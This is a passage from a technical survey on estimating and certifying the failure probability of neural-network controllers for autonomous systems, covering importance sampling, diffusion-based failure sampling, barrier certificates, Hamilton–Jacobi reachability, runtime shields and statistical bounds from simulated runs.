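The policy-gradient method with four proposals gave the best result for fixed sizes, 0.11. Plain Monte Carlo would need about two million runs to reach that accuracy, 40 times as many.

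With normally distributed pushes, a single proposal usually produced only one of the two falls, and the resulting estimate was about half the true probability. The ideal proposal for an upright pendulum has two peaks, one for each direction, but a single normal distribution has only one. Corso and colleagues therefore trained several proposals at once. They assigned each run to the proposal most likely to have produced it and updated each proposal only with its own runs, so that each could specialise in one fall.

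The 0.11 may overstate the error in the estimates, because some of the deviation could come from error in the reference value. The average signed error was also +0.11, so essentially all ten estimates were above the reference. The reference came from five million Monte Carlo runs with about 126 failures, which gives it a standard error of 9 percent.

The more serious limitation was the number of random disturbances at each step. The pendulum receives one push per step, and in early experiments both methods failed when each step had many disturbances.

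### Longer runs and more disturbances

In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) attribute much of the difficulty of training a proposal to the training signal. Early in training, the proposal is far from the failures, and a few runs with huge weights dominate every update.

SPAIS keeps a set of runs and trains the proposal on all of them equally. In each round, it draws a new run for each one in the set. The new run replaces the old one with a probability equal to the new run's weight divided by the old run's, or always if the new weight is larger. Safe runs would normally have a weight of zero, so SPAIS replaces the sharp cutoff between safe and failing runs with a steep but smooth curve, which gives near misses a small positive weight. The final estimate uses the ordinary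 weights and the true definition of failure.

They compared four systems, again with 50,000 runs per estimate and ten repetitions. The last four columns give the average relative deviation.

| System | Steps | Random inputs per step | Failure probability | Monte Carlo | Cross-entropy | Policy gradient | SPAIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 20 | 1 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
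| Car at a crosswalk | 100 | 5 | 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 40 | 1 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.91 | 0.18 |
| F-16 ground avoidance | 200 | 6 | 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.74 | 1.13 | 0.94 | 0.09 |

The policy-gradient method was worse than plain Monte Carlo on every system except the pendulum. SPAIS had the smallest deviation on all four, including the F-16, where each run has 1,200 random inputs. The F-16 starts in a dive with its wings tilted, and its autopilot has to level the wings before it pulls up. SPAIS learned to increase the error in the measured roll angle just before the pull-up, which delays the manoeuvre until it is too late.

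These results show that importance sampling can work over a long horizon, but none of the failures were rarer than about one in 50,000. The reference values come from ten million Monte Carlo runs, which would probably contain no failures for a system with μ = 10⁻⁹. The accuracy of learned proposals is therefore much harder to check at that failure probability.

### Neural bridge sampling

If a simulator can report how its danger score would respond to small changes in the inputs, a sampler can use those gradients to move towards failure. Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, combine gradients with a softer form of splitting. Ordinary splitting removes every run below the current level. Their method instead multiplies the true density of a run by

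exp(−β · shortfall)

where the shortfall is the distance from failure, or zero if the run fails. At β = 0 this is the true distribution, and as β grows it approaches the distribution of failing runs. The program raises β in stages, moves the samples by Markov chain Monte Carlo with the help of the gradients, and estimates how much total probability remains at each stage. The product of these ratios, times the average correction for the last stage, gives μ.

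Each ratio is accurate only if neighbouring distributions overlap. Adding stages would increase the overlap but require more simulations. The method instead trains a normalising flow, an invertible neural network that reshapes one distribution into another, to bring the samples at every stage close to a standard normal distribution. The reshaped distributions overlap much more.

Sinha and colleagues gave every method the same number of simulator runs. The table shows plain Monte Carlo's mean squared error divided by each method's. This ratio is roughly how many times as many runs Monte Carlo would need to match that method's accuracy.

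| Test | Random inputs | Failure probability | Splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial two-region problem | 2 | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 73 | 232 |
| MountainCar | 2 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| Rocket landing, first design | 100 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 34 | 108 |
| Rocket landing, second design | 100 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.7 | 11 |
| Racing car, first driver | 24 | about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 | 4.8 |
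| Racing car, second driver | 24 | about 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.2 | 7.8 |

Researchers disagree about how well splitting copes with many random inputs. In their 2021 survey, Corso and colleagues write that it scales to more dimensions than the cross-entropy method, while the SPAIS researchers consider such methods generally feasible only in low-dimensional problems. In these tests, the number of inputs alone did not determine how well splitting worked. It did well on a rocket with 100 random wind-gust inputs, but worse than plain Monte Carlo on MountainCar, which has two inputs. MountainCar's failure region is very irregularly shaped, so the Markov chain explores it slowly.

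MountainCar, in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill, also shows that a proof can cover only a narrow set of conditions. Other researchers had formally verified its neural controller for a range of starting positions with zero initial speed. When Sinha and colleagues added a small random starting speed, the controller failed in about 16 of every million runs.

The two racing drivers had nearly identical average scores, 903 and 899, but the first was about 2.6 times as likely to have a disastrous race. The racing simulator does not provide gradients, so the program estimated them from a statistical model of it. This approximation may partly explain the smaller gain.

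### Flows and diffusion models

A normalising flow can also map each possible outcome to a point in a standard normal distribution. Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows*, train a flow on ordinary simulations and then run the cross-entropy method in this simpler space, so the search no longer has to fit a normal distribution to irregularly shaped clusters.

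On a racing car that drifts around a corner, the estimate was 4 percent too low, while the same search on the original outcomes gave an estimate 96 percent too low. The estimate was 46 percent too high on a small robot and 61 percent too low on the F-16. The F-16 error had a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points over 20 trials, so agreement between repeated runs would have wrongly suggested that the estimate was accurate.

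The failures were also fairly common, at 0.4 to 0.7 percent of runs. Training the F-16's flow took a million simulations, which would contain about 4,300 failures. Counting them would give the failure probability with a relative error of about 1.5 percent. A flow could still save work if engineers reuse it for many definitions of failure, an advantage that Kruse and colleagues describe.

Diffusion models can represent more complicated distributions. They start with random noise and remove it in small steps until a realistic sample remains. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) trains a diffusion model to generate whole sequences of disturbances, with the desired safety margin as an extra input. In each round, the method generates sequences for margins between the current threshold and failure, simulates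 them and lowers the threshold. It then retrains the model on all past runs with margins below the previous threshold. On a two-dimensional test problem, specifying the margin halved the number of rounds.

The rarest failure in the experiments was a lunar lander touching down outside its pad, which had a probability of 5.6 × 10⁻⁷ in a simulation with 400 random inputs. Collecting about a thousand examples by plain simulation took two billion runs, equivalent to 520 days on one processor core. After 100,000 training simulations, 67 percent of the diffusion model's samples missed the pad. The cross-entropy method, using two normal distributions, produced no failures.

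Delecki and colleagues measured the variety of the generated failures by coverage, the share of true failures that have at least one generated run nearby. Coverage was 88 percent for the lander and 98 percent for the F-16. They did not estimate the failure probability, which would require the probability density of each generated sequence. A diffusion model does not provide that density as directly as a normal distribution or a flow does. For now, the method produces varied, realistic failures that engineers can study or use to fit another proposal distribution.

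The lander always starts in the same state, but real traffic does not. Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, therefore also give the model the starting positions and speeds of two cars at an intersection. The model generates sensor errors that cause a crash from that start. They train a separate model for each direction the other car can approach from. In the rarest case, plain simulation needed 707 million runs to find 1,028 crashes, a rate of 1.45 × 10⁻⁶. Training the model for that case took 16 hours on one older graphics card.

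### One likely failure is not a probability

Adaptive stress testing, by Ritchie Lee and colleagues, also trains a neural network to choose disturbances, but the aim is to find the most probable failure it can. Training rewards the network for causing a failure and penalizes it for using unlikely disturbances. This gives engineers a realistic fault to fix during design.

The probability of that one failure is a poor estimate of μ. In the pendulum test with fixed push sizes, each step has a 37 percent chance of no push and a 1.6 percent chance of the strongest push to the right. If the pendulum fell whenever at least four of the 20 steps had that strongest push, the most likely failing sequence would have four strong pushes and 16 steps with no push, and its probability would be about 8 × 10⁻¹⁵. The total failure probability would be about 2.6 × 10⁻⁴, because the four pushes could come at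 any of 4,845 combinations of steps and the other pushes could vary.

Training also doesn't push the network to find other failures once it has found a good one. In the comparison by Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 91 percent of the method's runs on the lunar lander ended in failure, more than for the diffusion model, but they covered only 3 percent of the true failures. On the F-16, coverage was 0.2 percent.

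### Changing only the dangerous moments

A car can drive for an hour without any moment at which another driver could cause a crash. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) therefore change the behavior of surrounding traffic only in these critical states. They identify them with a measure that overestimates the chance of a crash within a short time, such as one second. In a critical state, a neural network sets the probability that the most threatening nearby vehicle makes a dangerous move, such as cutting in. All other vehicles still behave as they do in data from human drivers.

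This shortens the product of weights. In simulated 25-kilometre trips, 99.76 percent of steps were not critical. At that rate, a trip of 10,000 steps has only 24 factors that can differ from 1. If each factor had the same spread as in the earlier example with shifted pushes, the second moment of the weight would be about 400, compared with about 10¹⁰⁸⁶ if all 10,000 steps were changed.

The same idea makes training possible when crashes are rare. A reinforcement-learning program normally learns from every step, but almost all of those steps are noise if crashes seldom happen. Feng and colleagues remove the non-critical steps from the training data and join the rest. In a test where the network only had to maximize crashes, training on the critical steps succeeded, while ordinary training made no progress.

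The table lists the measured number of tests each approach needs to estimate a crash rate to within 30 percent. The first three rows come from simulation, and the last two come from a real car on a test track with virtual traffic around it.

| Setting | Tests with ordinary traffic | Tests with trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
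| Three-lane highway, 400 m | 100 million | 44,000 | 2,300 |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

On the three-lane highway, trips became 62 times as long, but total distance driven rose only from about 18,000 to 45,000 kilometres. This is the strongest evidence among these methods that importance sampling can work over long horizons. The result depends on most of the horizon being irrelevant to the crash, which is true of highway driving but not of a pendulum that needs constant balancing.

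For the shortest two-lane trips, Feng and colleagues also ran 234 million simulations with ordinary traffic. The crash rate was 1.58 × 10⁻⁷, and the weighted estimate from the trained traffic agreed within the measured precision. That rate implies only about 37 crashes in the ordinary runs, too few for the comparison to detect small errors, particularly for individual types of crash. On the tracks, a direct check would have taken more than 20 million physical tests.

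The main risk is a crash that develops in states the measure does not flag. Such crashes occur only at their natural rate, and each has a weight close to 1. The average crash in the two-lane simulation had a weight of about 0.00005, so one unflagged crash would count as much as 20,000 average ones. The estimate remains unbiased, but an experiment with 91,000 tests would probably contain no such crash, and its results would not show that one was missing.

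### Capping the weights

Defensive importance sampling can also provide a guaranteed upper bound on μ. In *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) first learn which region of starting states tends to lead to failure, concentrating simulations near the region's uncertain edge. They enclose the region in a polytope, a shape with flat faces. They then draw a share α of their samples from the polytope and the rest from the true distribution, which caps the importance weights at 1/(1 − α).

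With this cap, they prove an upper bound on μ that holds with a chosen confidence for any number of samples N. In a braking test with two cars, the gap between their bound and the true failure probability shrank roughly as 1/N, compared with 1/√N for the standard bound from plain simulation.

The guarantee requires many runs when failures are extremely rare. The limit includes a fixed term in addition to the estimate and its measured spread. With half the samples from each source and 95 percent confidence, this term is about 17/N, however good the learned region is. Certifying that μ is below 10⁻⁹ would therefore take at least 17 billion runs. Plain simulation could support the same claim with three billion runs if none of them failed.

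## Certificates that hold at every step

Most of the methods so far analyse a fixed number of steps, so a longer run needs a new analysis. A certificate avoids this by using a function of the state. If the function passes a check on single steps, the system is safe for any number of steps. Finding such a function and checking it in every relevant state are both hard.

### From one step to all later steps

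A discrete-time barrier certificate is a function B with three properties:

- B(s) ≤ 0 for every starting state s
- B(s) > 0 for every unsafe state s
- if B(s) ≤ 0, then B(next state) ≤ 0 for every allowed disturbance

The proof of safety is by induction. Every run starts with B at or below zero. By the third property, B is still at or below zero after one step, so the property applies again to the second step and every step after that. B is positive on unsafe states, so the run never reaches one.

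Take the earlier loop in which a two-neuron controller halves the state at every step, and add a push d of up to ±1:

s(t+1) = s(t)/2 + d(t)

The state starts between −1 and 1, and anything beyond ±2 is unsafe. The function B(s) = |s| − 2 is a certificate: it is at most −1 at the start and positive on every unsafe state. If |s| is at most 2, then at the next step it is at most 2/2 + 1 = 2, so B can't become positive.

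Unrolling this loop for 20 steps gives a program with 40 binary variables and about a million possible sign sequences. Checking the certificate takes one copy of the controller, with two binary variables, and the result holds for any number of steps. The check still depends on tight bounds. Interval arithmetic allows next states up to ±4, which is too loose to prove the third property, while linear bound propagation gives exactly ±2.

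With more than one state variable, the safety limit usually can't serve as the certificate by itself. Suppose the pendulum must stay within 1 radian of upright. At 0.99 radians, moving outwards at 1 radian per second, it is still within the limit, but 0.05 seconds later its angle is 1.04 radians whatever torque the network applies. The certificate has to exclude such states, so it must depend on angular velocity as well as angle.

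A Lyapunov function proves stability, meaning that the system settles at a target state. It is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, and it shrinks by at least a fixed fraction κ at every step:

V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ) · V(s)

With κ = 0.1, V falls to 12 percent of its original value in 20 steps. If disturbances can increase V by as much as ν at each step, the system may never settle, but it cannot leave the region where V ≤ ρ as long as ν/κ ≤ ρ. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* gives a general version of this condition. In the example loop, V = |s|, κ = 0.5 and ν = 1, so the smallest such region is again |s| ≤ 2.

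### Certificates for random disturbances

If the pushes follow a bell curve, no barrier of this kind will usually exist, because a large enough push can defeat any controller. The probabilistic version limits the average value of the certificate instead. It needs a function B that is never negative, is at least 1 on every unsafe state and at most γ on every starting state, and satisfies

average of B(next state) ≤ B(s)

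Such a function is a non-negative supermartingale. The probability that the system ever becomes unsafe is then at most γ. If each run is frozen when it becomes unsafe, the average of B over all runs starts at γ or less and never rises. B is at least 1 on every frozen run and at least 0 on the others, so the share of frozen runs is at most γ after any number of steps.

For example, a drone hovers 10 metres from a wall. Each second, a gust moves it one metre towards the wall with probability 1/3 or one metre away with probability 2/3. Let B = 2^(−D), where D is the distance to the wall in metres. The average after one step is

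(1/3) · 2^(−D+1) + (2/3) · 2^(−D−1) = 2^(−D)

so B stays constant on average. B is 1 at the wall and 1/1,024 at the start, which limits the probability of ever hitting the wall to about 0.1 percent. In this case the bound is also the exact probability.

### Letting the certificate rise

The drone is safe over an infinite horizon only because it tends to drift ever further from the wall. If the controller never lets it go beyond 10 metres, so that an outward gust at that distance has no effect, the drone will eventually hit the wall with probability 1, and no supermartingale can give a useful bound on that probability.

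Jagtap, Soudjani and Zamani (2018), in *Temporal Logic Verification of Stochastic Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, point out that the supermartingale condition presupposes a stable system whose noise vanishes at its resting point. They use a weaker condition that lets the average rise by a constant c at each step:

average of B(next state) ≤ B(s) + c

By the same argument, the probability of failure within T steps is then at most γ + c·T. The bound now depends on the horizon, but checking the condition takes no more work for a long horizon than for a short one.

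For the confined drone, B = 2^(−D) rises on average only at the 10-metre limit, by 1/3,072. This gives a bound of 33 percent on the probability of hitting the wall within 1,000 steps, while the true probability is about 15 percent. A tighter bound uses the expected number of steps until the drone hits the wall, which is 6,108 from the 10-metre limit. If B is instead 1 minus the expected number of remaining steps divided by 6,108, it starts at 0 and rises on average by exactly 1/6,108 per step, which gives a bound of 16 percent over 1,000 steps.

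After 6,108 steps, that bound reaches 100 percent and is useless. To limit the risk over 10,000 steps to one in a million, c can be at most 10⁻¹⁰, so even a tiny looseness in the one-step check would ruin the result. *Verification and Control for Finite-Time Safety of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Functions* (2019) generalizes the condition from a constant permitted rise to one that can depend on the state.

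### Where the cost goes

With a certificate, the size of the verification problem doesn't depend on the horizon. The pendulum's controller needs at most 50 binary variables for a one-step check, compared with 1,000 for 20 unrolled steps. But the check has to cover the whole region where B ≤ 0, which is normally much larger than the set of starting states. A larger region makes more neurons unstable and loosens the bounds on nonlinear dynamics.

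Someone also has to find the certificate function. If the dynamics and the certificate are polynomials, sum-of-squares programming can search for one. It proves that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares. Jagtap and colleagues use certificates to avoid dividing the state space into cells, and their examples have linear and polynomial dynamics. A ReLU controller is not a polynomial, so many researchers train a second neural network as the certificate.

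The certificate network then needs verification too. The third property of a barrier compares B in the current state with B in the next one, so the verification problem contains two copies of this network as well as the controller and the physics. Marzari and colleagues conclude that such methods shift the burden of verification rather than eliminate it.

The verifier α,β-CROWN can check these conditions, but it accepts only box-shaped input regions, and the region where B ≤ 0 usually has a curved boundary. Requiring the condition throughout a surrounding box would often reject a valid certificate. The tutorial on the tool instead rewrites the condition so that every state in the box must satisfy at least one of two inequalities:

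B(s) > 0, or B(next state) ≤ 0

States outside the certificate's region pass automatically.

Lyapunov functions are also hard to verify near the target state, where V and its decrease both approach zero and numerical bounds cannot distinguish them from zero. The usual solution is to leave out a small region around the target. The proof then shows that every run enters this region and stays there, but not that it settles exactly at the target.

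### Training a certificate that can pass

The simplest training method alternates between two programs. One trains the certificate on sampled states, and the other searches for states that violate the certificate's conditions and adds them to the training data. This method often needs a carefully chosen starting network, and the trained network may be hard to verify even if it is correct.

Certified training uses the verifier's bounds as the training objective. These bounds are differentiable, so gradient descent can adjust the network until the proof succeeds. For a two-dimensional quadrotor, *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* reports that a model trained this way was five times as fast to verify as one trained on counterexamples.

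In *Training with Hard Constraints*, Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to systems with continuous random noise. They train a non-negative function V that is at most 1 on starting states, at least β on unsafe ones, and falls on average until the system reaches its goal. The probability of reaching the goal before an unsafe state is then at least 1 − 1/β, so β = 100 guarantees at least 99 percent. Here V cannot be a ReLU network, because the condition for continuous noise involves second derivatives, which don't exist at points where a ReLU network's slope changes abruptly.

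Their program divides the state space into cells, bounds the worst violation in each and trains the network to reduce the total. When the total reaches zero, the certificate is proved and needs no separate verification. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables. It saves work by splitting only the worst cells and merging neighbours where it can, but the program's practical limit was about five dimensions. An earlier method for the same kind of system took the controller as given and had only two-dimensional examples.

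For larger systems, Kong and colleagues drop the cells and check the conditions at randomly sampled states. They fix every layer of the network except the last, so that each sampled state gives a linear constraint on the remaining weights. A linear program can then handle a very large number of samples. This worked in ten dimensions, but the guarantee is weaker. With high confidence, the conditions hold everywhere except in a small part of the state space. A run that enters this part has no protection there, and runs could enter it often despite its small volume, because the controller may keep steering the system into the same few states.

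### Computing the answer on a grid

Dynamic programming needs no guess at a certificate because it computes the failure probability directly, working backwards from the last step. Let V_k(s) be the probability of failure within k steps from state s. It is 1 for unsafe states. For safe states, V₀ is 0 and

V_k(s) = average of V_{k−1}(next state)

For the confined drone, 11 possible distances and 1,000 rounds of this calculation give the failure probability of about 15 percent.

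A longer horizon only adds rounds, so computing time grows roughly in proportion to T. The number of state variables is a much bigger problem. With 100 cells per axis, a system with six state variables has 10¹² cells, and storing one eight-byte number for each takes 8 terabytes. At a billion cells per second, each round takes about 17 minutes and 20 rounds take less than six hours. With 12 variables, one round would take about 32 million years.

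Probabilistic model checking applies the same kind of calculation to systems with a finite number of states. It can also handle more complicated requirements, such as visiting a charger before returning to base, by including in the state a record of what has happened so far. One yes-or-no record doubles the number of states, and ten multiply it by 1,024. Marzari and colleagues describe the resulting growth as exponential and consider exact verification intractable for high-dimensional systems or long horizons.

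A continuous system first needs a finite approximation that divides its states into cells, and treating all the states in a cell as one introduces an error. Some tools account for this error with interval Markov chains, which store the lowest and highest possible probability of each move between cells. These tools return a range for the failure probability instead of a single number.

### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

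Hamilton–Jacobi reachability is the worst-case counterpart for systems in continuous time. It computes a safety margin for every state: the closest that the system will come to failure if the disturbances are as harmful as possible. A simplified version with separate time steps is

M_k(s) = the smaller of l(s) and the lowest value of M_{k−1}(next state)

where l(s) is the distance to the failure region, or a negative number inside it. The lowest value is over all allowed disturbances, and M₀ = l. States with a positive margin are safe for k steps. This calculation doesn't wrap sets in boxes, so it avoids the growth that affects set propagation. But grid solvers compute the margin by numerical approximation, and a strict proof would also need a bound on that error.

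*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) applies the method to controllers that lack exact state information. In one test, an aircraft taxis along a runway while a neural network estimates its position and heading from camera images. The analysis replaces the image network with the true state plus a bounded error, so the network's size doesn't affect the analysis. With three state variables and about a million grid points, computing the margins for 20 seconds of motion took at most two seconds on a graphics processor.

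The method proved that the aircraft stays on the runway for error limits that cover up to 99.68 percent of the errors on a set of test images. The proof does not apply to errors outside those limits, which made up about one in 300 of the errors in the test data. The original controller failed verification when the limits were widened to cover 99.7 percent, but other settings of its two parameters passed.

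In a second test, a neural controller steers a lunar rover around obstacles in the dark. The rover's position error grows by 0.1 metres per second in each direction until it turns on its headlights. Bounding the controller's outputs with α,β-CROWN took about 30 minutes, and computing the margins for five seconds of motion took another 20 seconds. Lin and colleagues also simulated 10,000 runs from every grid point for a conventional version of the controller, but the simulations missed many of the unsafe states that the grid method found.

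They then compared the method with NNV 2.0, a set-propagation tool, on a simpler rover problem. NNV's estimate of the unsafe region was 1.9 times as large for a horizon of 0.5 seconds and 3.2 times as large for 2.5 seconds. NNV took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores, while the grid method took 27 seconds on a graphics processor. All of these problems have three state variables, few enough for a grid to be practical.

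### Reusing a proof from control theory

For some systems, engineers already know a safe rule and only need to show that the network follows it. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) presents a version of this approach called VerSAILLE. It starts from a control envelope, which defines the permitted actions in each state, and a proof that any controller obeying the envelope is safe forever. A network verifier then checks that the network always picks a permitted action. This check concerns only a single decision and doesn't include the physics, because the earlier proof already covers it.

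Suppose a car is closing on the vehicle ahead at 20 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to match the other vehicle's speed. If it makes a decision every 0.1 seconds, coasting until the next one uses another 2 metres. The envelope permits coasting only if the gap is more than 42 metres, so a network that coasts at 41 metres fails the check.

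Most network verifiers accept only linear conditions, so they cannot directly handle the squared speed in that rule. Teuber and colleagues developed a second method, Mosaic, to handle polynomial conditions. It encloses each curve between straight lines and passes the simplified conditions to an ordinary verifier. Because the lines only approximate the curves, some of the counterexamples are false alarms. Mosaic therefore checks the original polynomial condition exactly in the region around each counterexample where the network is linear. This makes the method sound and complete for ReLU networks.

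They tested the combination on a neural version of a vertical collision-avoidance system. There is a separate case for each previous advisory, and each network has six layers of 45 neurons. The analysis covered intruders in level flight up to 8,000 feet above or below the aircraft and 6 to 40 seconds away.

| Previous advisory | Result | Total time | Counterexample regions | First one found after |
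|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | 21 min | – | – |
| Do not descend | Safe | 17 min | – | – |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 5.5 h | 49,428 | 2 min |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 5.2 h | 34,658 | 5 min |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 4.1 h | 5,360 | 58 min |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 4.9 h | 11,323 | 22 min |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 3.7 h | 5,259 | 83 min |
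| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 4.5 h | 7,846 | 32 min |

The two "safe" results hold for any length of time, but only for runs that start inside the envelope's safe region, and the analysis leaves out "clear of conflict" advisories. When the intruder could also climb or descend, a partial search found counterexamples for these two cases as well. The "do not climb" proof needed Mosaic's exact check because the straight-line version alone produced false alarms.

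An action outside the envelope may not cause a collision, since the envelope may be stricter than necessary. But some of the counterexamples are clearly dangerous. In one, the network issues a descend advisory while an aircraft is climbing, and the two aircraft nearly collide six seconds later. With 270 neurons, these networks were the largest that Teuber and colleagues had verified. They report that earlier infinite-time proofs in similar settings covered networks of at most 30 neurons.

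Schwan, Jones and Kuhn (2022), in *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*, compare a neural network controller with a slower controller known to be stable. In their main example, the slower controller regulates a power converter with two state variables, current and voltage, and tolerates errors of up to 0.1 in its control signal. A network with two layers of 50 neurons imitates it. Using a mixed-integer program, they prove that the two controllers' outputs never differ by more than 0.073. The slower controller's stability proof treats this difference as an additional disturbance, so the network also keeps current and voltage within their limits indefinitely.

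Schwan and colleagues found that solving time grew exponentially with the number of neurons and layers. It also rose with the number of steps that the slower controller plans ahead, because each step adds constraints that need binary variables. The number of state variables does not directly affect solving time, which is an advantage over grid-based methods. They cite a statistical method that took roughly 500 hours to show stability with 99 percent probability on a problem of similar size.

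### Overriding unsafe actions

A runtime shield checks each action the policy proposes and replaces any that could lead to an unsafe state. The guarantee covers the policy and shield together, so the policy needs no separate verification, whatever its size.

Any barrier certificate can serve as a shield. In the example loop, the next state is s − u + d, where u is the action and the push d is at most 1 in size. The shield can allow any action for which s − u lies between −1 and 1, because the next state will then be within ±2. Hamilton–Jacobi methods similarly provide a shield that lets the policy act freely until the state reaches the edge of the safe region, then applies a precomputed safety action.

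This works only if the shield receives the true state. If the sensor reads 0.2 too low, the shield may allow an action that leaves the true s − u at 1.2, and the next state can be 2.2. The assumed limit on disturbances must also be correct, and a safe action must always be available. At s = 2, the controller needs an action of at least 1, so if the motor is limited to 0.9, no available action is safe.

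Lin and colleagues point out that the standard Hamilton–Jacobi safety controller assumes perfect knowledge of the state. For the lunar rover, they instead compute how long it can drive in the dark before its growing position error could lead to a collision. The rover turns on its headlights before that time runs out.

Computing time is another constraint. Some shields solve an optimisation problem to find the closest safe action, which Schwan and colleagues note takes a lot of computation while the system is running. Their power converter makes 10,000 decisions per second, or one every 100 microseconds. The simplified controller they tested on hardware already took 22 to 27.5 microseconds per decision. According to Marzari and colleagues, researchers have demonstrated shields for reinforcement learning mainly in small problems with discrete states.

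A shield can also make a system less useful. If the policy often proposes unsafe actions, the shield will choose many of the actions instead, and it is designed only to avoid failure. For example, a shielded car may stay safe by braking at every junction but never reach its destination.

### When the search finds nothing

The main objection to certificates is that a failed search doesn't show whether the system is safe. In the example loop, suppose the search considers only functions of the form |s| − r. If r is less than 2, a push can carry the state from inside the region to outside it. If r is more than 2, the region includes unsafe states. Only r = 2 works, so a search that tried only 1.9 and 2.1 would find no certificate even though the system is safe.

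In principle, every safe system has a certificate. The function B that equals −1 on every state the system can reach and 1 on all others satisfies all three properties. With random disturbances, the true failure probability from each state is a supermartingale and gives the tightest possible bound. But these functions may be too complicated for any polynomial or small network to represent. And because safety over unlimited time is undecidable in general, no method can find a proof for every safe system. *Sufficient and Necessary Continuous Barrier-like Conditions for Discrete-Time Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (2026) addresses part of this problem with necessary and sufficient conditions for continuous functions.

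Kong and colleagues prove that if a network satisfies all the conditions with some room to spare, dividing the state space finely enough will eventually overcome loose bounds and prove that it does. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find such a network, or that the number of cells will be manageable.

Counterexamples can help explain a failure. If the verifier returns a state that violates the one-step condition, the engineer can simulate the system from that state and see whether it fails. If it doesn't, the certificate is probably at fault. Mosaic lists every region where the network leaves its envelope, and engineers can use this list to retrain the network or decide where a backup controller should take over.

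Engineers can also change the controller. Kong and colleagues train it together with the certificate, so a violated condition can lead to a correction in either network. This doesn't help a regulator who has to assess a finished product, but it suits designers, whose controllers often fail the check because they are actually unsafe. Teuber and colleagues say the main obstacle to testing their method more widely is a shortage of neural controllers that are safe over unlimited time.

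## Statistical guarantees from simulated runs

When engineers can't find a certificate and the controller is too large for exact analysis, they can still simulate it many times and count the failures. Each complete run is one sample with two possible outcomes. As with any plain Monte Carlo estimate, the horizon and the network's size affect the time per run but not the number of runs needed. If the simulator runs the deployed software, the test also covers rounding errors, which proofs about ideal arithmetic leave out.

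### Runs without a failure

Suppose that n independent runs all succeed. If each run fails with probability μ, the chance of this is (1 − μ)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on μ is the value at which that chance drops to 5 percent:

(1 − μ)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives μ = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. A thousand clean runs show with 95 percent confidence that μ is below about 0.3 percent. Showing that it is below 10⁻⁹ takes about 3 × 10⁹ clean runs, or 35 days at a thousand per second. Raising the confidence to 99.9 percent increases the number of runs fairly little, by a factor of 2.3.

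The test still gives a bound on the failure probability if a few runs fail, but the bound is higher. It is 4.7/n after one failure, 7.8/n after three and 17/n after ten. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) uses the general rule that, with k failures in n runs, the probability of a safe run follows a beta distribution with parameters n − k and k + 1. The fifth percentile of that distribution is the 95 percent lower bound on the probability of a safe run.

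A system needs to be much safer than the limit to have a good chance of passing. If μ is half of 10⁻⁹, three billion runs will all succeed only 22 percent of the time. For a 90 percent chance of no failures, μ can be at most about 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹.

The steps within a run don't count as separate samples, because each depends on the one before. If the requirement concerns an hour of flight, each sample must be a full hour, and three billion samples add up to about 340,000 years of simulated flying.

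### What the confidence level refers to

The true μ is fixed, and the runs are random. "95 percent confidence" means that if many engineers repeated the whole test, at most 5 percent of them would report a bound below the true μ. It does not mean that a system that passes has a 95 percent chance of meeting the limit.

Suppose a regulator tests 100 controllers, of which 90 are slightly worse than the limit and ten are much better. About 4.5 of the worse controllers will pass by luck, and perhaps nine of the better ones will pass too. A third of the approved controllers would then be unsafe by the regulator's standard, although every test was valid.

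Repeating a failed test until the controller passes also invalidates the guarantee. A controller with a 5 percent chance of passing a single test has a 51 percent chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts. The engineer therefore has to set the number of runs in advance or use a test designed for early stopping.

### Statistical model checking

Statistical model checking applies these bounds to specifications about the order and timing of events, such as "visit the charger, then return to base within ten minutes". A program simulates complete runs, checks whether each one satisfies the specification, and treats the results as coin tosses. Ordinary probabilistic model checking has to include records of past events in each state, which multiplies the number of states, but a program that checks one finished run only has to store the records.

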